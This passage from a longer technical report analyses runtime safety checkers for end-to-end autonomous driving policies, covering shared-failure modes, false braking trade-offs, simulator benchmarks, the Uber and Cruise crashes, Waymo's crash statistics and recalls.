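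Redundancy still helped. A majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million tests, about a threefold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have been about 0.3, an improvement of more than a thousandfold.

It is hard to say how far these results apply to a policy and its checker. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had tested, and their longest program had only 1,004 lines. Their programs also all performed the same task, whereas a policy and its checker perform different ones. A rule against hitting detected objects doesn't share a policy's tendency to follow the lane, so errors in planning may coincide less often than in these experiments. Errors in perception may coincide more often, because the programs always received correct input, while a policy and a checker can both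 receive an image from a blinded camera. The experiments therefore can't provide a figure to replace the invented 20%, but they show that having separate teams build the two components isn't enough reason to set it to zero.

### What the policy and the checker may share

The most obvious reason a policy and its checker might fail together is a shared sensor. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes a learned monitor that takes the same inputs as the component it supervises. Such a monitor can detect that the component has misjudged a clear image, but it can't recover details lost to glare. Separate sensors can also fail together, for example when a knock to a shared roof mount shifts both the camera and the lidar.

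Even with good sensors, a checker can miss what the policy misses if it depends on the policy's interpretation of the sensor data. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhance Planning with Physics-informed Safety Controller for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, use one network to combine three cameras with lidar. The network outputs waypoints, a map of obstacles and the state of the traffic lights. A safety controller then adjusts the path to avoid the obstacles on the map, but if the network fails to detect a stopped lorry, the lorry won't be on the map. RiskMonitor crashed into an undetected bus for this reason. The checker that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues built for TFv6 also uses the policy's perception.

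*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) points out that a network can be wrong with high confidence, so its output scores alone aren't a reliable warning of its errors.

Adding more checks doesn't help if they all rely on the same wrong information. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Barak Or, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot with an outdated map. The planner proposes a shortcut through an aisle that looks clear on the map. The instruction "move to the target pallet" passes its check, and the motor controller accepts the speed because it relies on the same map. No component reports a fault. The example shows how this kind of failure can happen but doesn't measure how common it is. Barak Or published the review under the name of STATE16, a company he founded.

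Shared training data can make a policy and a learned checker fail together even when they are separate networks. If both learned from recordings in which nobody ever lay on the road, both may fail to recognise a person lying there. Ron and colleagues list overlapping training data and the shared specification as possible reasons for the coincident failures they observed, but their experiment can't separate the two. Collecting failures specifically for the checker gives it different training data, but this data includes only failures that engineers managed to produce.

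The policy and the checker can also share an assumption about other drivers. In most recordings, cross traffic stops at a red light, so a policy learns to drive on when its own light is green. A rule-based checker may assume that everyone obeys the law. If another driver runs the red light, the policy proposes to enter the junction and the checker approves. Better sensors wouldn't help, because both have already detected the other car correctly.

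Grover, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) make a general argument of this kind about large pretrained models that control robots and other machines. In their survey, *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge*, they conclude that verification added to such a model afterwards covers only part of the safety problem and degrades under the same distribution shifts as the policy. They add that runtime monitors depend on the same sensing and representations as the policies they supervise.

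This is an argument from the literature rather than a measured result, and it is stronger for checkers that use the policy's perception than for those with their own evidence. Grover and colleagues also object that calculating everything a large policy could do is too complex. A checker like Pek and Althoff's doesn't need to do that, because it examines only the path the policy has proposed, whatever network produced it.

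### Giving the checker its own evidence

In the invented example, a separate sensor could make a large difference. Suppose it detects 90% of the hazards that the common cause had hidden from the checker. The rate of dangerous actions that get through falls to

10⁻⁶ × (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 2.8 × 10⁻⁸

or about one seventh of what it was. To achieve this, the checker must be able to reject a path on the new sensor's evidence alone. If a network first merges all the measurements, it may learn to ignore the new sensor, as TransFuser++ ignored its lidar at the printed wall.

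If either of two sensors can trigger a rejection, there are more false interventions, because the car brakes for the false detections of both. Requiring both to agree removes most of these interventions, but then the checker misses every hazard that either sensor misses. Extra sensors also cost money and need regular calibration, because vibration and temperature changes shift them. Combining their data takes time too. Grover and colleagues cite delays of 10 to 40 milliseconds in the software that passes sensor data between programs. At 50 km/h, a car travels more than half a metre in 40 milliseconds.

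A checker can also look for solid objects without identifying them. With lidar, it can estimate the road surface, discard the laser returns from it, and treat anything left in the car's path as an obstacle. The checker then doesn't depend on a list of known objects, which it may otherwise share with the policy.

A lidar-based check works less well for small or distant objects. Lidar beams spaced 0.2 degrees apart vertically are 21 centimetres apart at 60 metres, so a low piece of debris may fall between two of them. The lidar may also detect spray, steam or a drifting plastic bag, none of which justifies an emergency stop. A filter that ignores such things can also ignore a real obstacle. The check also can't tell a child from a post.

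A checker on a separate computer can still stop the car if the policy's computer overheats or loses power. But two computers running the same network produce the same wrong output from the same image. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that hardware failures from physical wear are generally independent, but that this can't be assumed for software design mistakes. NVIDIA's software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA addresses shared design mistakes with two differently engineered systems, but they would still fail together if both relied on the same faulty sensor.

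The checker can also run late if it shares a computer with other programs. According to Grover and colleagues, background processing of lidar data can interrupt a safety monitor, and competition for memory can slow some robot policies from about 30 updates per second to between 6 and 12. A car at 50 km/h travels about half a metre between updates at 30 updates per second, and 2.3 metres at 6. The update rates come from small computers for robots, so a car's computer may do better. A second computer avoids this competition but adds cost, power consumption and heat.

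### Checking whether the measurements make physical sense

A checker can sometimes recognise bad information because it conflicts with the laws of motion. A car travelling at 50 km/h, 10 metres from the line at a red light, would have to brake at 9.6 m/s² to stop in time. Few cars can brake that hard, so the checker should no longer assume that this one will stop. Similarly, a lorry that was 30 metres ahead a tenth of a second ago can't have disappeared, so the checker can keep it in its map for a while after the detector loses it. However, this means the car may also brake for a false detection that has already vanished from the image.

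Or describes a checker that allows for uncertain measurements by accepting an action only if it is safe for every plausible state of the surroundings. His warehouse robot needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a safety margin, but its view is obstructed and it can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear space. The checker should therefore reject the movement even if the aisle is probably clear. The more uncertain the measurements are, the more often the robot has to stop. A margin around each detected object also doesn't cover objects the sensors missed, unless the checker treats hidden space as possibly occupied.

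RAIL, which Wasif and colleagues published in January 2026, gives its safety overrides more authority as signs of an attack or fault accumulate. It combines three signs, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The first, *c*, measures how far the car's actual turning differs from the planned path. The second, *t*, measures how soon the car would hit something, and the third, *o*, how unusual the lidar pattern is. The risk score is

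1 − (1 − 0.3*c*)(1 − 0.4*t*)(1 − 0.3*o*)

and RAIL intervenes when it exceeds 0.3. An imminent collision can raise the score to 0.4 by itself. A steering error or a strange lidar pattern can raise it only to exactly 0.3, so either needs at least slight support from another sign.

Above the threshold, RAIL selects an override, such as braking or a speed limit, and blends it with the policy's command:

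executed action = (1 − α) × policy's action + α × override

where α, the override's authority, grows with the risk. Suppose the policy wants to accelerate at 1 m/s² and the override would brake at 4 m/s². With α = 0.25, the car brakes at 0.25 m/s², and with α = 0.75 it brakes at 2.75 m/s². This makes a false alarm less disruptive, but it also means that the car may brake too gently at first when the danger is real. Blending can be dangerous for steering, since the average of a swerve to the left and a swerve to the right leads straight into the obstacle.

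Wasif and colleagues tested RAIL in a simulator, with a human able to take over. When they inserted false steering and pedal signals after the policy's output, the car crashed or left the road in 34% of the attacked runs, compared with 62% to 75% for three other learning methods. Under the false lidar obstacles described earlier, RAIL's 11% compares with 20% to 29% for the other methods. RAIL also trains its policy differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the overrides.

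A consistency check can reveal false steering signals because they make the car turn differently from the plan, and RAIL can measure that difference from the car's own rotation and speed. If the policy itself plans a path into a lorry and the car follows it accurately, there is no such difference. The false lidar obstacle, by contrast, affected RAIL's estimate of the time to collision itself. RAIL could detect that the lidar pattern was unusual, but it had no unaffected distance measurement to compare with the lidar's.

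An attacker who knows the checker's design may try to make both the checker and the policy fail at once, or to cause unnecessary braking.

### Measuring the miss rate that matters

To estimate P(*M* | *F*), engineers need examples of the policy's own failures and the checker's sensor recordings from each one. If the checker catches all *n* failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/*n* on its miss rate. With 30 failures, that bound is still about 10%. If the policy fails once per million miles, collecting 30 failures would take about 30 million miles, and a better policy would require even more. A simulator can produce failures much faster, but the result depends on how realistically it reproduces glare, spray and other conditions that might affect both the policy and the checker.

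The estimate also applies to only one version of the policy. Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, found in simulated driving that improving the policy could make its checker less effective. Further training could even make the policy safer by itself but the car as a whole less safe. Suppose a policy fails ten times over some distance and the checker catches nine of the failures. Retraining removes six of those nine but introduces one new failure that the checker misses. The policy now fails only five times, but the number of failures the checker misses rises from one to two.

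## Do interventions reduce total harm?

A checker can catch most of the policy's dangerous actions and still cause more crashes than it prevents, because false interventions and badly chosen fallbacks can lead to crashes.

### The balance of harm

Let *B* be the number of crashes per mile that the checker prevents, *f* the number of false hard brakes per mile, and *q* the probability that a false hard brake causes a crash. Let *r* be the number of additional crashes per mile that the fallback causes when it responds badly to a real hazard. The checker reduces the number of crashes if

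*B* > *fq* + *r*

In an invented example, the policy proposes one dangerous action per million miles and the checker prevents 80% of the resulting crashes, so *B* is 8 × 10⁻⁷. If one false hard brake in 1,000 causes a crash and the fallback never makes a real danger worse, *f* must be below 8 × 10⁻⁷ / 0.001 = 8 × 10⁻⁴, or one false hard brake per 1,250 miles. That is one per 50 hours of driving at 25 mph, or one per 1.8 million decisions at ten decisions a second.

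The checker in the earlier example, with its 1% false-alarm rate, would fail this test. If each false alarm made the car brake hard, the checker would prevent 99 crashes in 10 million decisions and cause about 100.

The limit on false hard brakes gets stricter as the policy improves. If the policy proposed a tenth as many dangerous actions, the limit for the same checker would be one false hard brake in 12,500 miles. A checker that makes the car safer now could therefore make it more dangerous once the policy improves, even if the checker stays the same.

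Counting crashes also ignores how severe they are. A low-speed collision from behind usually does less harm than hitting a pedestrian. If the average prevented crash would have done ten times as much harm as the average crash from false braking, the check could falsely brake hard up to once every 125 miles without increasing total harm. But the harm would fall on different people, with fewer injured pedestrians and more injured passengers and following drivers.

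### Five rules added to an unchanged policy

In August 2026, Patiño Idarraga and colleagues published a simulator test that shows both benefits and drawbacks. They placed their checker between TFv6 and the car's controls and left the network unchanged. Four of the checker's five rules limit acceleration or require braking. They cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, and pedestrians who are in the car's way or about to be. The fifth limits steering, and the amount it allows generally falls to a quarter when the car's speed doubles. If the policy's command breaks a rule, the checker replaces it with the nearest permitted command.

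Most of the braking rules start from the highest speed at which the car could still stop within the available distance *d*. With braking *b*, that speed is √(2*bd*). If *v* is the car's speed, the limit on the pedal command is

(√(2*bd*) − *v*) / *k*

where 1 is full throttle, −1 is full braking, and *k* is a constant that determines how strongly the checker reacts. Suppose the car is 20 metres from a red light and can rely on braking at 4 m/s². The highest safe speed is 12.6 m/s, so a car travelling at 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) is slightly too fast. If *k* is 5 m/s, the limit is about −0.25, or a quarter of full braking. When the evidence for a red light is weak, the checker restricts the car less.

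To avoid false interventions, the obstacle rule considers only obstacles near the policy's planned path, and it narrows that corridor when the policy is already steering around something. A rule that reacted to everything in a fixed box ahead would brake for cars parked at the kerb and for oncoming traffic in bends. Within the corridor, the checker brakes for any solid object the radar detects, even one the network can't identify, and this stopped the car at a wall with a picture of a road on it.

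Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran the combination on the Fail2Drive routes with three random seeds. The collision and speed figures are shares of the unfamiliar routes.

| Measure | TFv6 alone | TFv6 with checker |
|---|---|---|
| Success Rate, unfamiliar routes | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Driving Score, unfamiliar routes | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Success Rate, familiar routes | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Driving Score, familiar routes | 90.2 | 86.7 |
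| Collision with a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Collision with a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Collision with a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Driving below the minimum speed | 72.3% | 92.0% |

Across 300 runs on the unfamiliar routes, pedestrian collisions fell from about 19 to 9, and collisions with fixed objects fell from 45 to 23. Vehicle collisions fell only from 14 to 10, which could be due to chance. But the car drove too slowly more often, and timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points.

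The Driving Score hardly changed on the unfamiliar routes because it penalises a stalled car as well as a crash. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues see this as a fault of the score and want benchmarks to treat cautious stops and collisions as different kinds of outcome. Hitting a pedestrian is much worse than arriving late, but stopping also has risks on a real road, which short simulated routes test poorly.

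The checker was less helpful where the policy already drove well. On Bench2Drive, it lowered TFv6's Success Rate from 99.0% to 94.8% and its Driving Score from 94.5 to 89. Whether it reduces failures overall depends on how common unfamiliar situations are. Let *s* be the share of routes that are unfamiliar. On Fail2Drive, the checker gained 10.6 points of Success Rate on those routes and lost 1.0 on the others, so it reduces the number of failed routes only if

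10.6*s* > 1.0 × (1 − *s*)

which means that *s* must be above 8.6%. With the 4.2-point loss from Bench2Drive instead, *s* must be above 28%. Ordinary driving probably contains far fewer unfamiliar situations than that. The checker could still reduce harm there if most of the failures it adds are timeouts and most of those it removes are crashes.

The results for TFv6 alone come from the public leaderboard, while Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran the version with the checker themselves. Differences between computers or simulator runs may therefore explain part of the change. They could more easily explain the one-point loss on familiar routes, which is only 3 of 300 runs, than the gain of about 32 runs on unfamiliar routes.

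This checker relies largely on the policy's own perception, and it can stop the car but cannot propose a new path.

### Finding a way out after a rejection

*AutoAgent0* (October 2026) describes a system that addresses both limitations when it supervises SparseDriveV2, because it has a separate detector and can plan a way out after a rejection. Its vision-language model chooses from a library of 15 manoeuvres, such as waiting, creeping forward, reversing or passing in the next lane. Ordinary code turns the choice into a path, which the checker tests. If the path fails, the model receives the reason and can choose again, with at most three attempts. If no path passes, the car brakes.

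The table shows the effect of adding these parts one at a time, averaged over familiar and unfamiliar Fail2Drive routes. If a version has no recovery manoeuvres, it brakes after a rejection.

| Version | Driving Score | Success Rate | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 66.5 | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| with checker | 69.1 | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| with checker and separate detection | 76.0 | 74.0% | 0.050 |
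| with recovery manoeuvres as well | 80.0 | 83.4% | 0.145 |

The checker alone prevented 79% of the collisions but slightly lowered the Success Rate, because many of the cars that no longer crashed didn't arrive either. Separate detection improved both figures. Adding recovery manoeuvres then helped many more cars finish but nearly tripled collisions, because a car driving around an obstacle can hit something that a stationary car would not. Whether the manoeuvres reduce total harm on a real road depends on what happens to cars that stop instead.

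A badly chosen manoeuvre can be worse than braking. When the system picked manoeuvres at random, there were 0.210 collisions per route, four times as many as with braking, and the Success Rate was one point lower.

Changing the checker's strictness shows the same conflict. The checker gives a path a score of zero for some faults, such as a predicted collision. Otherwise, time to collision and progress contribute up to 5/12 each, and staying in the lane contributes 2/12. A path needs a score of 0.43 to pass, so it can fail on one of these three counts but not on two. A path that comes too close to a pedestrian always fails. In a test on 34 routes, requiring 0.43 led to 2 collisions and 2 timeouts. Raising the required score to 0.60 led to 1 collision and 8 timeouts, and raising it to 0.84 led to no collisions but 12 timeouts. With so few collisions, small differences mean little, and the nearby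 settings of 0.40 and 0.45 led to 4 and 5 collisions.

*AutoAgent0* also compares the system with six other ways of supervising SparseDriveV2, using one run on each of 160 routes. All six lowered the Success Rate. A braking rule based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety reduced it from 63.8% to 55.6%, while AutoAgent0 raised it to 83.8%. However, the other methods could replace the policy's path only with one that scored higher, and the score rewards progress. In one run, the braking rule called for the car to slow down for animals crossing the road, but the policy's path scored higher, so the car followed it and hit them. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how a braking rule with a full veto would have performed.

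Even the complete system started a recovery about 20 times per kilometre. Many of these recoveries were probably justified, because the routes are short and full of hazards, but the rate is still very far from one false hard brake in 1,250 miles. On NavSafe-∞, a benchmark with photorealistic images, the system raised SparseDriveV2's Success Rate from 48.8% to 63.6%, but the share of driving within set limits for acceleration and turning fell from 93.4% to 76.0%.

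The simulator also paused while the vision-language model chose a manoeuvre. In a separate test, Anthropic's Opus 5, the model used in the main experiments, took a median of 4.7 seconds per request, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel 65 metres. *AutoAgent0* acknowledges that the results therefore don't show that the system would provide protection during a similar delay on a real road. The final fallback, braking, doesn't have to pass the checker.

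### Two crashes on public roads

Two well-documented crashes show that too little intervention and a bad fallback can each injure people. Neither car is known to have had a checker supervising an end-to-end policy, and two cases are too few to show how common such errors are.

The first happened in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, after Uber had restricted its test cars' emergency braking to limit false alarms. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the events from the car's data. The car was travelling at about 44 mph at night when a woman walked across the road pushing a bicycle. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the category changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it didn't predict that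 she would cross in front of the car. It detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking by more than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second so that it could verify the hazard or the human operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The software did not warn the operator when the delay began.

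After the delay, the software would use its maximum permitted braking only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator had been looking down, and a television show was streaming on her phone. The car hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her. The Los Angeles Times (2018), citing the preliminary findings, reported that Uber also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

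When the software detected the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact, travelling at 43 mph. By a rough calculation, immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph. But Uber limited how quickly braking could increase, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s² and would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Removing only the one-second delay would therefore have helped little. The car was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before the impact, and if the software had predicted her path correctly then, ordinary braking at about 2.7 m/s² would have been enough to stop it.

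Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its category changes, and to use the maximum permitted braking even when this can't prevent a collision but can make it less severe.

The second crash happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. This account comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. Cruise and its parent company, General Motors, commissioned the report to examine what Cruise told the authorities. The report doesn't assess the safety of Cruise's cars.

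The engineering firm Exponent investigated the technical causes of the crash for Cruise. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the taxi had correctly detected and tracked the pedestrian but then misclassified the impact as a side collision, which led it to pull over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists two further errors. The taxi failed to detect where the woman was, and it misjudged its own position, although it was already in the lane next to the kerb. Fox Business adds that a side camera showed her feet and lower legs until the taxi stopped. The software briefly detected her legs but didn't classify or track her.

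Pulling over is a sensible fallback after a minor side collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash. But if a person is under the car, it should stay where it is. To choose correctly, the software has to identify what the car has hit, immediately after an impact that may have moved the person out of view of most sensors. A rule to remain stationary after any collision would have prevented the dragging. It would also leave cars blocking traffic after minor scrapes, but in a case like this, that harm is much smaller than the harm the rule prevents.

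### Phantom braking

Drivers call sudden braking with no obstacle ahead "phantom braking". The best-known cases involve Tesla's driver-assistance system rather than a separate checker, but they give some idea of what false braking does in real traffic. In February 2022, after more than 300 complaints, the US road safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation that initially covered an estimated 416,000 cars (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022).

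The case covered 695,000 cars and about 25,900 reported incidents when NHTSA closed it in June 2026. According to the agency's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), cars traveling at highway speeds typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA identified no collisions, and complaints had fallen to 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The agency cited the low demonstrated hazard, but stated that closing the case doesn't mean there is no defect.

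If the reported incidents were a random sample of false braking, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about one in 8,600 on the probability that an incident causes a crash. Using that bound for *q* in the invented example would raise the limit from one false hard brake in 1,250 miles to one in about 145 miles.

That would be too optimistic for a driverless car. The Teslas slowed briefly without stopping completely, and a driver could override the braking. A checker that brakes to a standstill gives following drivers less time to react, and nobody in a driverless taxi can press the accelerator. The reports also aren't a random sample, since they depend on which drivers complained.

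Counting only collisions leaves out some of the harm, because hard braking can also injure people without a crash. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* summarises workplace injury data that TechCrunch obtained on test drivers at Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Dozens of them suffered injuries in 2025, including sprains and whiplash. The most common cause was sudden braking, often for debris that didn't exist. The data is incomplete and doesn't show how often cars braked this way per mile, so it can't provide a value for *f*.

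### When stopping is unsafe

Whether a hard stop causes a crash depends largely on the car behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, 10 metres apart. The front car brakes at 8 m/s², and the driver behind takes one second to react and then also brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car hits the front one at about 28 km/h. If the front car brakes at 4 m/s² instead, and the rear car still brakes at 8 m/s², the gap never falls below 6 metres. But the front car's stopping distance doubles from 12 to 24 metres, so it would hit a real obstacle 15 metres ahead.

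A checker should therefore take account of both the probability *p* that the danger ahead is real and the probability *q* that braking will cause a crash behind. If braking always prevents the first crash, and both crashes would be equally harmful, a hard stop reduces the expected harm when

*p* > *q*

On an empty road, *q* is close to zero, and even a low probability of a crash ahead justifies braking. With a lorry close behind, *q* might be 50%, and the checker should stop the car only if a crash ahead is fairly likely. If the crash ahead would do ten times as much harm as one from behind, because a pedestrian may be in the road, a 5% probability would be enough. To use this rule, the checker must track the traffic behind and predict how it will react.

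A car that stops without a collision can still cause harm by staying where it is. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, had documented 55 cases that year of robotaxis interfering with emergency responses, according to FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road*. Some robotaxis stopped in front of fire stations, and others stayed at emergency scenes for up to 30 minutes. A delayed ambulance doesn't appear in the robotaxi's crash record, even if a patient dies as a result.

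A fallback that is acceptable for one car can also be dangerous when many cars use it at once. In Wuhan, a system malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the middle of the road, Engadget reports. A checker installed across a fleet could have the same effect if a faulty update made it reject every path. Engineers can limit this risk by updating a few cars at a time and by giving each car a way to leave the traffic lane that doesn't depend on the failed component.

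## What road records and safety rules can prove

The most direct evidence about a driverless car's safety is how often it crashes. Outsiders can calculate that rate only for Waymo, because other US operators publish little or nothing about how far their cars drive without a human driver.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. The company compares its crashes on surface streets with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. The preprint compares about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with 222 billion miles driven by people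 in the same urban areas and years, excluding motorways.

| Comparison | Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's rate lower by (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Any injury | about 183 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | Crash a person would report to police | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
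| Teoh and colleagues | Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |

The crash counts and intervals in Waymo's two rows are approximate calculations from its published figures, with the human rate taken as exact. Teoh and colleagues' study used an independent method but relied on mileage supplied by Waymo and crash reports that companies write themselves.

Estimates of Waymo's safety benefit depend heavily on how the human benchmark is calculated. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that adjustment, its overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Teoh and colleagues use unadjusted police records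 and average over the whole urban area, including Oakland, where Waymo didn't operate. They found only 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco, but a benchmark for the city's dense centre might well show a larger reduction.

Teoh and colleagues also had to decide which crashes to count, because companies must report scrapes that ordinary drivers would not report to the police. They read the description of each crash and discarded 308 of the 372 involving driverless Waymo cars as too minor. Notes of police involvement offer a check on their judgement. Across all companies, these notes appear for 16% of the crashes they considered too minor, 42% of the doubtful ones and 68% of the clear ones. If the same shares hold for Waymo's driverless cars, police were involved in about 83 crashes instead of 64, and the reduction shrinks to 59%, which is still large.

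Part of the difference in injuries has nothing to do with driving skill. In 31 of the 64 crashes, the Waymo car was empty, so fewer people could be hurt. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't prove that a car is as safe as a sober, attentive driver.

The data also shows no sign that the cars' braking causes more rear-end collisions than human driving does. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another car 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. The second estimate is based on only 13 crashes, so its interval extends from 65% less often to 3% more often. Unnecessary braking could still cause some collisions that a car with fewer false interventions would avoid.

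### Outcomes that are still too rare

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes, but this is weak evidence that the fleet is safer than human drivers. At the human rate in their data, 50 million miles would result in 1.1 fatal crashes on average, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 33% chance of recording none.

At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo doesn't publish its fatal crashes separately and says it has too few miles to detect a significant difference. If its cars had been in two fatal crashes, for example, their true rate could be between 4% and 120% of the human rate. The fleet has driven nearly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure applies only if nobody has died and the car hasn't changed.

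A longer driving record gives clearer evidence about injuries to people outside cars. Teoh and colleagues had only three crashes with cyclists, so their data were compatible with anything from 62% fewer such crashes to 3.7 times as many. Waymo's longer record has 9 injury crashes with cyclists, against 65 expected from its benchmark, and 7 with pedestrians, against 93 expected. Even if those benchmarks were twice too high, both reductions would still be large. At 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a 96% reduction in injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, with an interval of 87% to 99%.

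For other companies, even common outcomes are impossible to judge. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that IIHS wants NHTSA to make all operators disclose their mileage. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes its president, David Harkey, calling Waymo's cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale." But he says the present reporting system can't support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

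### Why the crash rate can't isolate the checker

Suppose one company's policy proposes a dangerous action every 10,000 miles and its checker stops 99% of them. Another company's policy proposes one every million miles and has no checker. Both fleets would take one dangerous action per million miles, so their crash records would look alike. Waymo's record is likewise evidence about the combination of its policy, checker, sensors, remote assistants and choice of roads.

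To separate them, someone would need a log of every path the checker rejected and an estimate of what would have happened if the car had taken it. Waymo could replay each rejection in a simulator with the checker switched off. It could also compare software releases that differ only in the checker, but nobody would want to test cars on public roads without one.

Waymo's figures also combine many software releases. If a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes and drove 5 million miles, it would cause about three extra crashes, too few to notice among the 183 already on record.

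### School buses, floods and roadworks

Recalls and investigations give more detail about individual failures. In the US, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street on 22 September 2025. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA learned of this from the media. Since Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

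Waymo told Insurance Journal (2025) that the bus's lights and stop sign weren't visible from the car's angle. If so, the policy and the checker may have lacked the same information. Poor visibility explains the car's approach from the side street better than the end of the manoeuvre, when it drove along the side of the bus with the extended arm. Alternatively, the car may have recognised the bus and chosen the wrong response. NHTSA's opening document doesn't name a failed component.

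Waymo updated the software in all its cars by 17 November, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The NTSB records that it later filed a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles. Officials in Texas had counted at least 19 illegal passes of school buses since the start of the school year. Five of them came after Waymo assured the Austin school district on 5 November that updates were in place, according to a letter from the district quoted in School Bus Fleet. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update. Waymo said its fixes were sufficient and declined to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

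The flooded-road recall of May 2026 is more revealing. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted, covers 3,791 vehicles and describes the defect as slowing but not stopping. The failure therefore came after the car had detected the hazard to some degree. Perhaps the policy underestimated the danger and the checker had no rule for deep water, or perhaps the detection was too uncertain to trigger a rule. Waymo left the report's cause field blank. Its interim remedy was to keep cars away from places and weather with a high risk of flooding while it developed a permanent one.

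Waymo also left the cause blank in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles that could drive into closed motorway construction zones. One car did so in Phoenix on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April, all after passing signs that the ramp was closed. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo attributes the defect to giving other motorway hazards too much priority "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. The first would be an error in choosing an action and the second an error in perception. This distinction matters most for a checker, but the report doesn't settle it. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority, and slows the car when it may be in one.

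Twelve of these 13 events happened on two days. Every car ran the same software, so one closure could cause errors in several of them. The rule of three assumes that miles are independent, so clusters like these make a clean record weaker evidence than its mileage suggests.

In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation, and Waymo reported that the injuries were minor. The car may have braked as early as physically possible, in which case its earlier speed would matter more than any veto. The notice that opened the investigation doesn't establish whether it braked that early.

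NHTSA's main investigation of poor visibility concerns Tesla's supervised driving software, which relies on cameras. The agency opened it in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. It is examining whether the software can detect when visibility is too poor for its cameras and respond in time. The crashes alone don't show whether the software failed to detect the poor visibility or detected it and kept driving. A human driver was also responsible for supervising the car.

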